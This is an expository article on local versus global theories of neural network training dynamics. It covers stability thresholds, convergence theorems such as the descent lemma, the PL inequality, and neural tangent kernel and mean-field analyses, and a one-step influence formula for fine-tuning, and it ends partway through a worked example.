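# Local versus global analysis of neural network training dynamics

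## What local and global analysis of training mean

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training sets them through many small corrections. Researchers who study training dynamics examine how the parameters, and with them the network's predictions, change from one correction to the next, and where they end up. In global analysis, they study the whole run and try to prove where it finishes. In local analysis, they work out in detail what happens in a small piece of the run, such as a single step or the effect of one training example on another, often using methods from physics.

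The split between local and global analysis comes from the complexity of a full training run. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that nothing about training is hidden, since anyone can write down the update rule and record every weight and gradient. A single update is one line of algebra, but a run consists of a great many updates, each starting from the weights the last one produced, in a space with as many dimensions as the model has parameters (hundreds of billions for a large language model).

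### Loss, gradient and curvature

We write θ for the full list of parameters and f(x; θ) for the network's output on an input x. The loss L(θ) is a single number that measures how badly the outputs fit the training data. *Optimization for deep learning* (Sun, 2019) lays out the standard set-up, in which the loss is the average of a penalty on each training example. For a numerical target, the penalty is often the squared error. For classification, it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

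The gradient ∇L(θ) collects the slopes of the loss, one per parameter, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the other way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The number η is the learning rate, or step size. Computing the gradient over a full training set takes a lot of computation, so practitioners nearly always use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the same rule to the gradient from one randomly drawn example or a small batch of them, called a minibatch. An SGD step can raise the total loss, but it takes much less computation, and the errors in its gradient estimates tend to average out over many steps. Much theory still concerns the full-batch version because it is the easiest to analyse.

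Gradient flow is even easier to analyze. It is the smooth path that gradient descent would follow if its steps were infinitely small. It obeys the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), so theorists can use calculus instead of tracking a sequence of separate steps.

Most local analysis starts from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its derivatives at that point. For a small displacement δ of the parameters,

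L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·δ + ½ δᵀH(θ)δ

The first-order expansion stops after the gradient term and approximates the loss surface as a tilted plane. The second-order expansion includes the last term, which adds curvature. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. The sharpness, S, is the largest eigenvalue, and therefore the greatest curvature in any direction.

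To first order, a gradient step δ = −η∇L lowers the loss by η‖∇L‖² at any learning rate η, which cannot be right when η is large. The second-order term adds back at most ½η²S‖∇L‖², so under the second-order approximation the step must lower the loss if ηS < 2 and the gradient is nonzero.

The same expansion works for the network's output. Suppose the network has a single output and takes one step on a training example x′. Its output on some other input x then changes, to first order, by −η times the slope of the loss with respect to the output on x′, times

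K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(x′; θ)

where the gradients are with respect to θ. This K is the tangent kernel. When the two output gradients point the same way, a step on x′ carries the output on x along with it; when they are perpendicular, the output on x stays put, to first order. For a linear model f = θ·x the gradient is just the input, so K is x·x′ and never changes. In a neural network K depends on the current parameters and can drift as training proceeds.

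### A parabola and the threshold 2/η

One example, small enough to solve completely, recurs all through the subject. Take a single parameter x and the loss L(x) = ½Sx², a parabola with curvature S and its minimum at zero. The gradient is Sx, so a step of gradient descent gives

x → x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS, so after t steps x is (1 − ηS)ᵗ times its starting value. It shrinks to zero exactly when 1 − ηS lies strictly between −1 and 1, which for positive S means S < 2/η.

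With η = 0.01 the threshold is 200. Start at x = 1 and try three curvatures.

| Curvature S | Factor 1 − ηS | First values of x | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | about 0.001 |
| 200 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 |
| 250 | −1.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 | about 57.7 |

At S = 150, each step overshoots the minimum and lands half as far away on the other side, so the process converges. At S = 200, it alternates forever between two points of equal height. At S = 250, each overshoot is bigger than the last. The step points toward the minimum in all three cases, since the gradient always points away from it, but at S = 250 the step is too long for the curvature. Gradient flow has no such threshold. On the same parabola, x decays smoothly as e^(−St) for any positive S and never crosses zero.

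Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, extend the calculation to many dimensions. Along each eigenvector of the Hessian, gradient descent on a quadratic behaves like an independent one-dimensional problem with its own curvature. They illustrate this with curvatures 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the threshold is about 22 and both coordinates converge. At η = 0.11 it is about 18, so the flatter coordinate still converges while the steeper one blows up, and one bad direction is enough to ruin the whole thing. That is why the largest eigenvalue gets a name of its own. (A negative eigenvalue means a direction that curves downwards, and there the iterates run away at any positive learning rate.)

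The second-order expansion of a network's loss around the current parameters is quadratic, even though the loss itself is not. If the sharpness at those parameters exceeds 2/η, gradient descent would diverge on this approximation, but it may not diverge on the real loss. Cohen and colleagues trained a small network at η = 0.01 until its sharpness reached 2/η = 200. The parameters began to oscillate with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic, but the run did not diverge.

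### Local in time, in parameters and in data

Theorists use the word "local" for at least three restrictions, and a result can be local in one of them and global in another.

An analysis of training is local in time if it covers one update or a handful, and global if it covers the whole run, from its starting point to wherever it stops or converges. Ren (2025) chooses the local approach in his University of British Columbia doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. He begins with how a model's behaviour changes after one or a few updates, rather than following a randomly initialized model to convergence.

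An analysis is local in parameter space if it applies only to parameters in a particular region, however long they stay there. A Taylor expansion around θ is local in this sense because it is accurate near θ and unreliable further away. A local minimum is also defined by its neighbourhood, since no nearby point has a lower loss, whereas a global minimum has the lowest loss anywhere. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a simple function on which gradient descent ends with a sharpness just below 2/η, as it does on networks. They explained this final sharpness through a rigorous analysis of what they call "a large local region", and report only observations outside it. Their analysis is therefore local in parameter space, although it covers training to the end of the run.

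"Global", applied to parameter space, can mean reaching the lowest point anywhere, or reaching it from any initialization. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) explains that gradient descent on a convex function (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) reaches a global minimum from any start. With no constraint on the function, the most that anyone can prove is convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Which stationary point it reaches depends on the start, and it could be a saddle, which is neither a minimum nor a maximum. The lecture notes *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) say that gradient descent is a local method and can have no global guarantee in general, but that on networks of practical size it always finds a global minimum of the training loss. Much of the global theory is an attempt to explain that success.

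An analysis that is local in data studies a pair of examples, the one the model has just trained on and another whose prediction the analyst watches. Ren calls them the updating example and the observing example, and the change in the prediction is the one-step influence. An analysis that is global in data studies averages, such as the loss over the training set or the expected error on fresh data. Neither analysis replaces the other, because an average can improve while the prediction on a particular example gets worse.

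An analysis can be local in one sense but not in another. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, are local in data because they trace a model's prediction back to individual training examples, but they measure the effect of those examples on the finished model rather than the effect of a single update. Ren starts with an analysis that is local in all three senses. It covers one update and one pair of examples, and its first-order expansion holds only near the current parameters.

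### What kind of result it is

A reader needs to know both a result's scope and what supports it. The literature mixes statements with three kinds of support, sometimes within a single paper.

An unconditional theorem holds for every case in its stated class, with no further property to check. For example, under gradient flow on any differentiable loss, the chain rule gives dL/dt = −‖∇L‖², so the loss never rises. Results this general tend to be weak. A loss that never rises and cannot go below zero must approach some value, but that value could be arbitrary, as Sun remarks of the same argument for gradient descent.

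More informative results are usually theorems under stated assumptions. Sun cites a classical one. Suppose that ‖∇L(w) − ∇L(v)‖ ≤ β‖w − v‖ for every pair of parameter settings w and v, so the smoothness constant β limits how fast the gradient can change. Then gradient descent with a fixed step size below 2/β drives the gradient to zero, provided the loss has a lower bound. This is the same threshold as for the parabola, with β in place of S. But Sun notes that no such global β exists for neural networks. Even a toy network that multiplies two weights a and b, with loss ½(ab − 1)², has curvature b² in the direction of a, and b² has no upper limit. The theorem therefore applies to neural networks only if someone can show that the run stays in a region where a usable β exists.

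Some analyses are approximations that researchers check by experiment. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2025) uses what it calls informal mathematical reasoning to derive a differential equation for the time-averaged path of an oscillating optimizer, then compares the equation with real training runs. It leaves a rigorous proof as an open problem, because a proof would require assumptions about the loss that the researchers would not know how to justify. Agreement with experiment can be very good evidence, but it covers only the architectures, datasets and learning rates that were tested.

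Gradient descent on a parabola provably diverges from any nonzero starting point when S > 2/η. Applied to a neural network near its current parameters, this result is an approximation, and its accuracy has to be measured.

### Ren's case for a physics-like theory

Ren thinks deep learning needs more approximate, local work, and he argues for this by contrasting two styles of theory. "Math-like" theory aims at provable guarantees under well-defined assumptions; his examples include convergence proofs for gradient descent. "Physics-like" theory treats a network as a complex dynamical system and builds approximate models to explain and predict its behaviour, since a perfect model may be unattainable. He places his own thesis closer to the physics-like end.

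Part of the case for local analysis comes from how people now train models. Theorists often assume training to completion or aim at a global optimum, while practitioners stop early based on held-out performance and accept a point at or near a good local optimum. Convergence analyses typically begin from random parameters, but fine-tuning, the subject of Ren's longest chapter, begins from a pretrained model. Real datasets contain outliers and may be far smaller than a theorem requires. Modern architectures are also often too complicated to describe precisely with mathematics.

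Ren's main example is how quickly algorithms change. Trust Region Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method from 2015, came with strong guarantees, and Ren says its 2017 successor, PPO, kept similar backing. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO, 2023), which fine-tunes a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, is equivalent to PPO in an ideal setting, but this equivalence leaves open questions about its use on real language models. Ren then lists seven descendants of DPO and seven of GRPO, a related reinforcement learning method from 2024. Thirteen of the fourteen date from 2024 or 2025. Some drop parts of the original design. For example, GPG, a GRPO variant, removes both the clipping that limits each update and the penalty for straying from a reference model. A proof tailored to any one of these methods could be obsolete within months. But their losses all involve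 gradients of the log-probability of the model's responses, so an account of how one gradient step changes those probabilities can carry over from each method to the next.

Ren acknowledges that the physics-like approach sacrifices mathematical rigor, and he regards both styles as essential, with the math-like one as the solid foundation. His own central formula, for example, drops terms of order η². He argues that these terms are negligible over one step or a short stretch of training when the learning rate is small, but grants that they can matter over the long run. His closing chapter also leaves the extension from the kernel regime to feature learning for future work. In the kernel regime the tangent kernel hardly changes, while in feature learning the network's internal representations change substantially. He describes feature learning as the more general and common case.

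Early stopping is a good reason to care less about theorems on the endpoint of training, but a much weaker reason to study single steps, because a run that stops early may still contain many thousands of steps, even if it starts from a pretrained model. Ren proposes to understand one step first and then scale up to the accumulated influence of many. That plan is reasonable, but it needs separate evidence that the analysis of one step extends to many.

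Giving up rigour and narrowing the scope are separate choices, so a physics-like theory does not have to be local. Simon and colleagues also prefer accurate average-case predictions to rigorous worst-case bounds, but in the programme they call learning mechanics, they mostly look for coarse statistics of the training process, well above the level of single examples. Zhu and colleagues, conversely, prove results about a region. Of Ren's reasons, the turnover of algorithms best supports making both choices.

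## What global convergence theorems guarantee

Sun cites the classical theorem that a fixed step size below 2/β drives the gradient to zero. The proof is short enough to give in full, and it derives a statement about the whole run from an inequality about a single step. Most convergence proofs for neural networks reuse this argument in some form.

### The descent lemma

Suppose the gradient changes by at most β‖w − v‖ between any two parameter settings v and w. Walk from v to w in a straight line. If the gradient kept its starting value the whole way, the loss would change by ∇L(v)·(w − v). In fact the gradient drifts, but a fraction s of the way along it has drifted by at most βs‖w − v‖. Adding up the drift from s = 0 to s = 1 gives an error of at most ½β‖w − v‖², so

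L(w) ≤ L(v) + ∇L(v)·(w − v) + ½β‖w − v‖²

This looks like the second-order expansion with β in place of the curvature. The difference is that it holds exactly, at any distance. Now let w be the point that one gradient step reaches from v = θₜ:

L(θₜ₊₁) ≤ L(θₜ) − η(1 − ηβ/2)‖∇L(θₜ)‖²

This is the descent lemma. When η < 2/β, the bracket is positive, so every step lowers the loss unless the gradient is zero.

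To get from one step to T steps, add the inequalities for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1. The intermediate losses cancel, which leaves

η(1 − ηβ/2) Σₜ ‖∇L(θₜ)‖² ≤ L(θ₀) − L(θ_T)

The right-hand side can never exceed the initial loss minus the lowest possible loss L\*. So the squared gradient norms, however many there are, have a bounded sum, and the smallest of them is no bigger than their average. With η = 1/β,

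minₜ ‖∇L(θₜ)‖² ≤ 2β(L(θ₀) − L\*)/T

If β = 200, the starting loss is 2.3 (the loss of a ten-class classifier that gives every class equal probability) and L\* = 0, then the bound is 920/T. This guarantees a gradient of length 0.01 or less within 9.2 million steps.

This is the clearest example in the subject of an inequality about one step that extends to a theorem about the whole run. It extends because the same β applies at every point and the total decrease in loss can't exceed the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss. The inequality involves no approximation, so no error accumulates across steps, as it can in an analysis that drops terms of order η² at each step.

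This conclusion is weak because the parameters may not converge even when the gradient goes to zero. On the loss log(1 + e^(−x)), for example, gradient descent increases x without bound while the gradient shrinks. Networks trained at ordinary learning rates also often violate the condition η < 2/β and still make progress.

### From a small gradient to a small loss

A small gradient implies a small loss if the slope has to be steep wherever the loss is high. Boris Polyak wrote down a condition of this kind in 1963, and Stanisław Łojasiewicz published a more general one in the same year. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, revived it for machine learning. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality requires that, for some μ > 0 and every θ,

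½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ(L(θ) − L\*)

At η = 1/β the descent lemma guarantees a drop of at least ‖∇L‖²/(2β) per step. The PL inequality turns that into a drop of at least μ/β times the excess loss, so

L(θₜ) − L\* ≤ (1 − μ/β)ᵗ (L(θ₀) − L\*)

The excess loss shrinks by a constant factor per step. Optimization papers call this geometric decay "linear convergence" because the logarithm of the excess loss falls along a straight line. The loss need not be convex. Karimi and colleagues give the example x² + 3 sin²x, which satisfies the inequality with μ = 1/32. Its second derivative, 2 + 6 cos 2x, ranges from −4 to 8, so β = 8 and the guaranteed factor is 255/256. The bound on the excess loss halves about every 177 steps.

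If the PL inequality holds everywhere, every stationary point is a global minimum, though there may be many of them. For neural networks this is too much to ask. Karimi and colleagues point out that typical deep feed-forward networks have stationary points that are not optimal. Some of these are spurious local minima, meaning local minima that are not global. Safran and Shamir published a paper in 2018 under the title *Spurious local minima are common in two-layer ReLU neural networks*. (ReLU is the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero.)

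Complexity theory also limits what these theorems can guarantee. Blum and Rivest proved decades ago that training a neural network is NP-complete if one assumes nothing about the data or the network, as Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) note in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*. An algorithm that solved every case efficiently would prove P = NP, which few researchers expect, so a theorem that gradient descent quickly reaches a global minimum on every network and dataset is unlikely. This is a worst-case result, and gradient descent may still succeed on wide networks or benign data. But any theorem that guarantees fast convergence to a global minimum needs a restrictive assumption, and identifying it helps a reader see where the theorem applies.

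The usual way around these obstacles is to prove the PL inequality only along the path that training takes. Write u for the vector of predictions on the n training inputs, y for the targets, and L = ½‖u − y‖² for the loss. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the output gradients, one per training example. The chain rule gives ∇L = Jᵀ(u − y), and therefore

‖∇L‖² = (u − y)ᵀ JJᵀ (u − y) ≥ λ_min ‖u − y‖² = 2λ_min L

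where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ. The entries of JJᵀ are the tangent kernel values K(xᵢ, xⱼ) for pairs of training inputs. So if λ_min stays above some positive number for the whole run, that number does the work of μ.

### Very wide networks that barely move

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler named the tangent kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) restates their theorem that the kernel of a fully connected network approaches a fixed limit as the width of every layer goes to infinity, and stays at that limit up to any finite training time. With the kernel fixed, the predictions follow a linear differential equation, which is easy to solve. But real networks have finite width, and a claim about where training ends must cover unlimited training time.

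Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, removed both limitations for a two-layer ReLU network with m hidden neurons,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ·x)

Each weight vector wᵣ is drawn from a standard Gaussian, each aᵣ is set to +1 or −1 at random, and only the wᵣ are trained. Under gradient flow, the predictions u obey du/dt = H(t)(y − u), where H(t) is the matrix JJᵀ at time t. A four-step proof shows that H(t) stays well-behaved.

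1. At the random start, H is close to its infinite-width average. The smallest eigenvalue of that average, λ₀, is positive as long as no two training inputs are parallel.
2. H depends on the weights only through which neurons are active on which inputs. If every weight vector stays within a small radius R of its start, few neurons switch on or off, and the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ₀/2. This R does not depend on m.
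3. While that eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2, the squared error decays at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t). The gradients die away with it, so no weight vector ever travels further than √n ‖y − u(0)‖/(λ₀√m).
4. That distance shrinks as m grows, and R does not. In a wide enough network the weights cannot reach the edge of the region where step 2 holds.

The weights stay close to their initial values as long as the eigenvalue stays large enough, and the eigenvalue stays large enough as long as the weights stay close. The argument is not circular, because neither condition can fail first, so both hold throughout training. A similar proof works for gradient descent with a step size η of order λ₀/n², where each step multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2.

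This analysis is local in parameter space and global in time. It covers the whole run because the parameters never leave the neighbourhood. For the theorem to hold with probability 1 − p, the width must be of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴p³). For a thousand training examples, n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸. Du and colleagues ran experiments with a thousand random inputs and found that wider networks converged faster, fewer of their neurons switched and their weights moved less. These trends agree with the theory, although the networks were far narrower than the theorem requires.

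Allen-Zhu and colleagues extended the approach to SGD and to deep ReLU networks, including convolutional networks and residual networks, which add each layer's input back to its output. Their proof requires a width polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and 1/δ, where δ is the smallest distance between two training inputs. They concede that the polynomials are large and might not apply directly in practice. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, Zou, Cao and colleagues (2018) proved a similar result for binary classification, again by showing that the weights stay close to their random initial values.

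Because that region is so small, these theorems are also a poor account of deep learning. If each neuron's weights stay close to their random initial values, the neuron responds to much the same inputs as it did before training, and the network has learned no features. Akiyama (2025), in *Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima*, notes that deep learning in practice often outperforms kernel methods, including those built on the tangent kernel. So the kernel regime is one way gradient descent can fit a training set with a non-convex loss, but probably not the main way successful networks do it.

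### Infinitely many neurons that do move

The other route from 2018 changes one factor in the formula. Divide the sum over neurons by m instead of √m:

f(x) = (1/m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ·x)

Under the 1/√m scaling, each of m neurons needs to move only about 1/√m to change the output by a fixed amount, provided their effects add up. Under the 1/m scaling, each neuron has to move by an amount that does not shrink with width, so features change even in the infinite-width limit.

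In that limit, the average over neurons becomes an integral over a probability distribution ρ, which gives the proportion of neurons with each setting of (a, w). The output is linear in ρ, so mixing two populations of neurons in equal parts averages their predictions. The squared error is therefore convex in ρ, although it is non-convex in the individual weights. Training moves the neurons, which changes ρ. This description in terms of ρ is called a mean-field limit, a term from physics. Mei and colleagues (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks*, described how ρ changes under SGD with a partial differential equation. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, analysed the gradient-flow version with optimal transport theory, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another.

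Mean-field proofs of global convergence need assumptions beyond convexity, because gradient descent can only move existing neurons gradually, whereas a solver for the convex problem over distributions could place them anywhere. If all the neurons start out identical, for example, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, so even an infinitely wide network behaves like a single neuron. Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, list the common assumptions that prevent such traps: conditions on the support of the initial distribution (which neuron settings it includes), on homogeneity (how the output scales with the weights), on regularity, or on added noise. They also note that the conclusions are often asymptotic, with no convergence rate.

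The mean-field guarantees have other gaps. Du and colleagues observe that Chizat and Bach need an infinitely wide layer and treat ReLU networks only at a formal level. Mei and colleagues study the expected loss over fresh data, and Du and colleagues found it unclear whether that framework could explain why training fits a finite training set. According to Akiyama, most mean-field guarantees cover only networks with two or three layers. Mean-field analysis describes feature learning, which kernel analysis cannot, but it provides much weaker guarantees for depth, finite width and convergence speed.

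### Stationary points without the width

One way to drop the width requirement is to guarantee a weaker result at the end of training. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, August 2026) gave the first convergence rate with no condition on the width, depth, initialization or dataset. The theorem covers full-batch gradient descent on feed-forward networks with a single output. The activations must be smooth, which allows tanh and GELU (a smoothed relative of ReLU) but excludes ReLU. The loss on each example must be nonnegative and smooth as a function of the output, as squared error and binary cross-entropy are.

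The proof repairs the descent lemma. The curvature of Sun's toy network grows like the square of its weights, and Mu and Klabjan show that this is the general pattern. In a network with D layers, a polynomial of degree 2D − 2 in the parameter norms, times a factor that depends on the current loss, bounds how fast the gradient can change. They then choose each learning rate ηₜ small enough for the current norm and loss, so that every step lowers the loss by at least ηₜ‖∇L‖²/(2D). Summing works as before, with one complication. If the parameters grow, the learning rates shrink, and the run could in principle grind to a halt before the gradient gets small. They prove that the norms grow slowly enough to prevent this, and conclude that after T steps

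minₜ ‖∇L(θₜ)‖² = O(1/T^(1/D))

For a ten-layer network, making this bound ten times smaller takes ten billion times as many steps. If the parameters stay bounded, the usual 1/T rate applies.

The constants also make the prescribed learning rate very small. For a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 3,072 numbers each, it is below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the parameter norms reduce it further. In their experiments, Mu and Klabjan therefore keep the formula's dependence on the norm and the loss but replace its constants with a tuned factor. This schedule converged faster and more steadily than constant learning rates of comparable size. The result supports the way their rule depends on the norm and the loss, but the theorem does not cover the step sizes they used.

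One of their runs suggests that training can approach a stationary point while the loss remains high. They trained networks whose layers share weights, so that depth could vary without changing the number of parameters. The two-layer network got stuck at a higher loss than the deeper ones. When they extended the run from 100 to 1,000 passes over the data, the loss stayed flat while the parameters kept growing. They interpret this as an approach to a stationary point at infinity.

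Two months earlier, *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) had covered a wider range of architectures, including transformers. It shows that, for the squared error and almost every initialization, gradient descent reaches a region where the gradient is below a chosen threshold. The building blocks must be analytic (equal to a convergent power series near every point), and one layer must be wider than the number of examples times the data dimension. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that means over 150 million neurons. Mu and Klabjan call this width requirement "highly unrealistic", although it is milder than some kernel-regime conditions.

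Wang also assumes a local dissipative condition, which limits how strongly gradient steps can push the parameters away from some reference stationary point. Any differentiable loss with a continuous gradient satisfies this condition for some constant, but a bad constant enlarges the region in which the parameters can move and so lowers the learning rate the theorem allows.

A further theorem in the same paper shows that every stationary point outside a set of measure zero (one that a random draw has no chance of hitting) is a global minimizer. This follows from the earlier inequality, because a zero gradient forces a zero loss wherever λ_min is positive. However, the two theorems together do not show that training reaches a global minimum. Wang proves that the iterates avoid the exceptional set, but a sequence can stay outside a set and still converge to a point in it, and this set contains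 every stationary point that is not a global minimizer. λ_min may also get arbitrarily close to zero as training goes on.

Neither paper covers Adam, the popular optimizer that rescales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients. *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (Ibragimov and Jentzen, July 2026) covers plain gradient descent and eleven variants, including momentum, RMSprop and Adam, in one framework. It assumes analytic activations, full-batch gradients and a learning rate that decays like t^(−ν), with ¾ < ν ≤ 1. Under these assumptions, the parameters themselves converge to a single stationary point, which is a stronger result than a vanishing gradient, and the theorem bounds the rate. At ν = 0.8, for instance, the loss approaches its limiting value at least as fast as a constant over t^0.2.

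This is possible because every analytic loss satisfies a local inequality, related to the PL inequality, near each of its stationary points. It bounds the size of the gradient from below by a power of the difference in loss from the stationary point, which prevents the optimizer from drifting along a flat valley forever. However, Ibragimov and Jentzen assume that the parameters stay bounded, which rules out cases like the two-layer run whose parameters kept growing.

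### Global minima for restricted models and other algorithms

To prove convergence to global minima without enormous width, recent work restricts the model or changes the algorithm. In October 2026, Zhang and Peyré restricted the model to a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn, with no activation in between. Such a network can represent only linear functions, but its loss is still non-convex in the weights.

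The toy loss L = ½(ab − 1)² is the smallest example, and their argument is easy to follow on it. Under gradient flow,

dL/dt = −2(a² + b²)L

so the loss decays exponentially unless a² + b² goes to zero. The difference a² − b² stays constant along gradient flow, so a² + b² can never fall below |a₀² − b₀²|. The loss therefore decays at least as fast as e^(−2|a₀² − b₀²|t). If a₀ = 1 and b₀ = −1, this bound gives nothing, and rightly so, because the flow slides into the saddle at a = b = 0 and stops with a loss of ½. A random start has no chance of landing exactly on such a path.

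For matrices, Zhang and Peyré replace |a₀² − b₀²| with what they call the support gap, g, which they compute from the covariance of the neurons' initial weights. If g > 0 and the loss, as a function of the product of the two matrices, is smooth and satisfies the PL inequality with constant κ, then under gradient flow the excess loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2κgt). Gradient descent also converges geometrically if its step size is below an explicit threshold. The number of randomly drawn neurons needed to make g positive with high probability is proportional to the rank of the covariance they are drawn from. This is far fewer neurons than n⁶, and both layers move substantially during training.

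They also show that the gap condition cannot simply be dropped. If every neuron's input and output weights are initially nonzero only in the first coordinate, and the target involves only the second, the gradient is zero and the weights never change. For deep linear residual networks, they also need to assume a bound on the layers' products throughout training, which the initialization alone does not guarantee.

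Akiyama proved that block coordinate descent converges to global minima for nonlinear networks of any depth. The algorithm gives every hidden layer a separate variable for its output on each training example, and penalizes any mismatch between that variable and what the layer computes. It then works backwards from the output, adjusting one layer's weights or variables at a time by gradient steps. Each of these smaller problems is far easier than optimizing all the layers together. If the activation is strictly increasing, it has an inverse, so a layer with a well-conditioned weight matrix can produce whatever value the next layer needs.

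The theorem guarantees that the total loss falls below any chosen ε after a number of gradient computations that grows roughly as nD log²(1/ε). Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, meets the activation condition. For ordinary ReLU, Akiyama adds skip connections, forces the auxiliary variables to be nonnegative and freezes the output layer.

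The theorem requires the training inputs to be linearly independent, which is restrictive because there can then be no more examples than input dimensions. Under that condition, even a plain linear model can fit the training set exactly. The experiments stay within this limit, with 500 examples in 600 dimensions. The theorem does cover deep nonlinear networks whose weights move more than the kernel regime allows, but it has little bearing on gradient descent on all the weights at once, which is how people train networks.

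No theorem discussed here shows that ordinary gradient descent reaches a global minimum when training a deep nonlinear network of practical width on typical data. Given the hardness results, proving this would require identifying the properties of real data and initializations that make training succeed, and nobody has done that yet.

### What a perfect convergence theorem would leave out

A proof of global convergence would establish the loss at the end of training, but many different networks share that loss. Du and colleagues note in a footnote that a wide two-layer network can reach zero training loss by training only its first layer or only its second, but the two procedures learn different prediction functions. These functions agree on the training inputs, but the convergence theorem does not determine their values on other inputs. Akiyama also bounds the gap between training and test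 error, but that gap is an average over inputs, so the bound does not determine the prediction on any particular input.

A convergence theorem also leaves out most of what happens before training converges. Suppose a linear model f(x) = θ·x has two parameters, both starting at zero, and two training examples. Example A has input (3, 1) and target 3. Example B has input (1, 0) and target 0, so the model fits B exactly before training. Gradient descent then minimizes L = ½‖u − y‖² with η = 0.05.

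| Step | Loss | Prediction on A (target 3) | Prediction on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 2.18 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 2.84 | 0.53 |

Global convergence theorems apply here because the loss is convex and satisfies the PL inequality with μ ≈ 0.09, and the step size is well below 2/β ≈ 0.18. The run converges geometrically to the unique global minimum, where both predictions are exact. Yet the prediction on B gets worse for the first seven steps, peaks at about 0.80, and then takes around 150 steps to lose half of its error. At step 100, the loss is thirty times lower than at the start, but the prediction on B is still worse than at the start. The error on B was initially zero, so the first update came entirely from A. It moved the prediction on B by η times the error on A times the inner product of the two inputs, which is 0.05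 × 3 × 3 = 0.45.

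## The effect of one training step on one prediction

The product above gives the exact change in the prediction on B because that model is linear. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) derives a similar product for neural network classifiers trained with SGD. That product is approximate because a network is not linear in its parameters, and it has an extra factor because a classifier's probabilities must sum to one.

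### Deriving the formula

For each input x, a classifier with C classes computes C scores called logits, z(x). The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

We want to find how one SGD step on an updating example x_u with label y changes log p(x_o), the vector of log-probabilities on an observing example x_o. J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters, with one row per class and one column per parameter.

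1. The step moves the parameters by δ = −η∇L(x_u), where L(x_u) = −log p_y(x_u) is the cross-entropy.
2. The parameters affect the loss only through the logits, so the chain rule gives ∇L(x_u) = J(x_u)ᵀG, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. Since L = −z_y + log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), differentiating gives G = p(x_u) − e_y, where e_y has a 1 in the label's position and 0 elsewhere. So G is the gap between the prediction and the label.
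3. On the observing example, a first-order Taylor expansion gives Δ log p(x_o) ≈ A J(x_o) δ. Here A contains the derivatives of the log-probabilities with respect to the logits. Since log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), it equals I − 1pᵀ, where p = p(x_o) and 1 is a column of ones.
4. Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

Δ log p(x_o) = −η A K G + O(η²), with K = J(x_o) J(x_u)ᵀ

K is again the tangent kernel, but with C outputs it is a C × C matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the gradient of logit i on x_o and the gradient of logit j on x_u.

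Multiplying a vector by A subtracts a weighted average of its entries from every entry, with the probabilities p(x_o) as weights. This centring is necessary because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. (The appendix of the paper prints the entries of A transposed; Ren's thesis has them the right way round.)

*Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (Ren, Guo and Sutherland, 2022) gives an earlier version of the formula that tracks probabilities instead of their logarithms. To first order, the change in each class's probability is the change in its log-probability multiplied by its current probability, so A becomes diag(p) − ppᵀ while K and G stay the same. The choice matters for unlikely classes, because the log-probability of a class with a probability of one in a million can change a great deal while the prediction as a whole barely changes.

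### One step with three classes

Suppose the updating example has p = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and its label is class 1. The observing example has p = (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), K is the identity and η = 0.1.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
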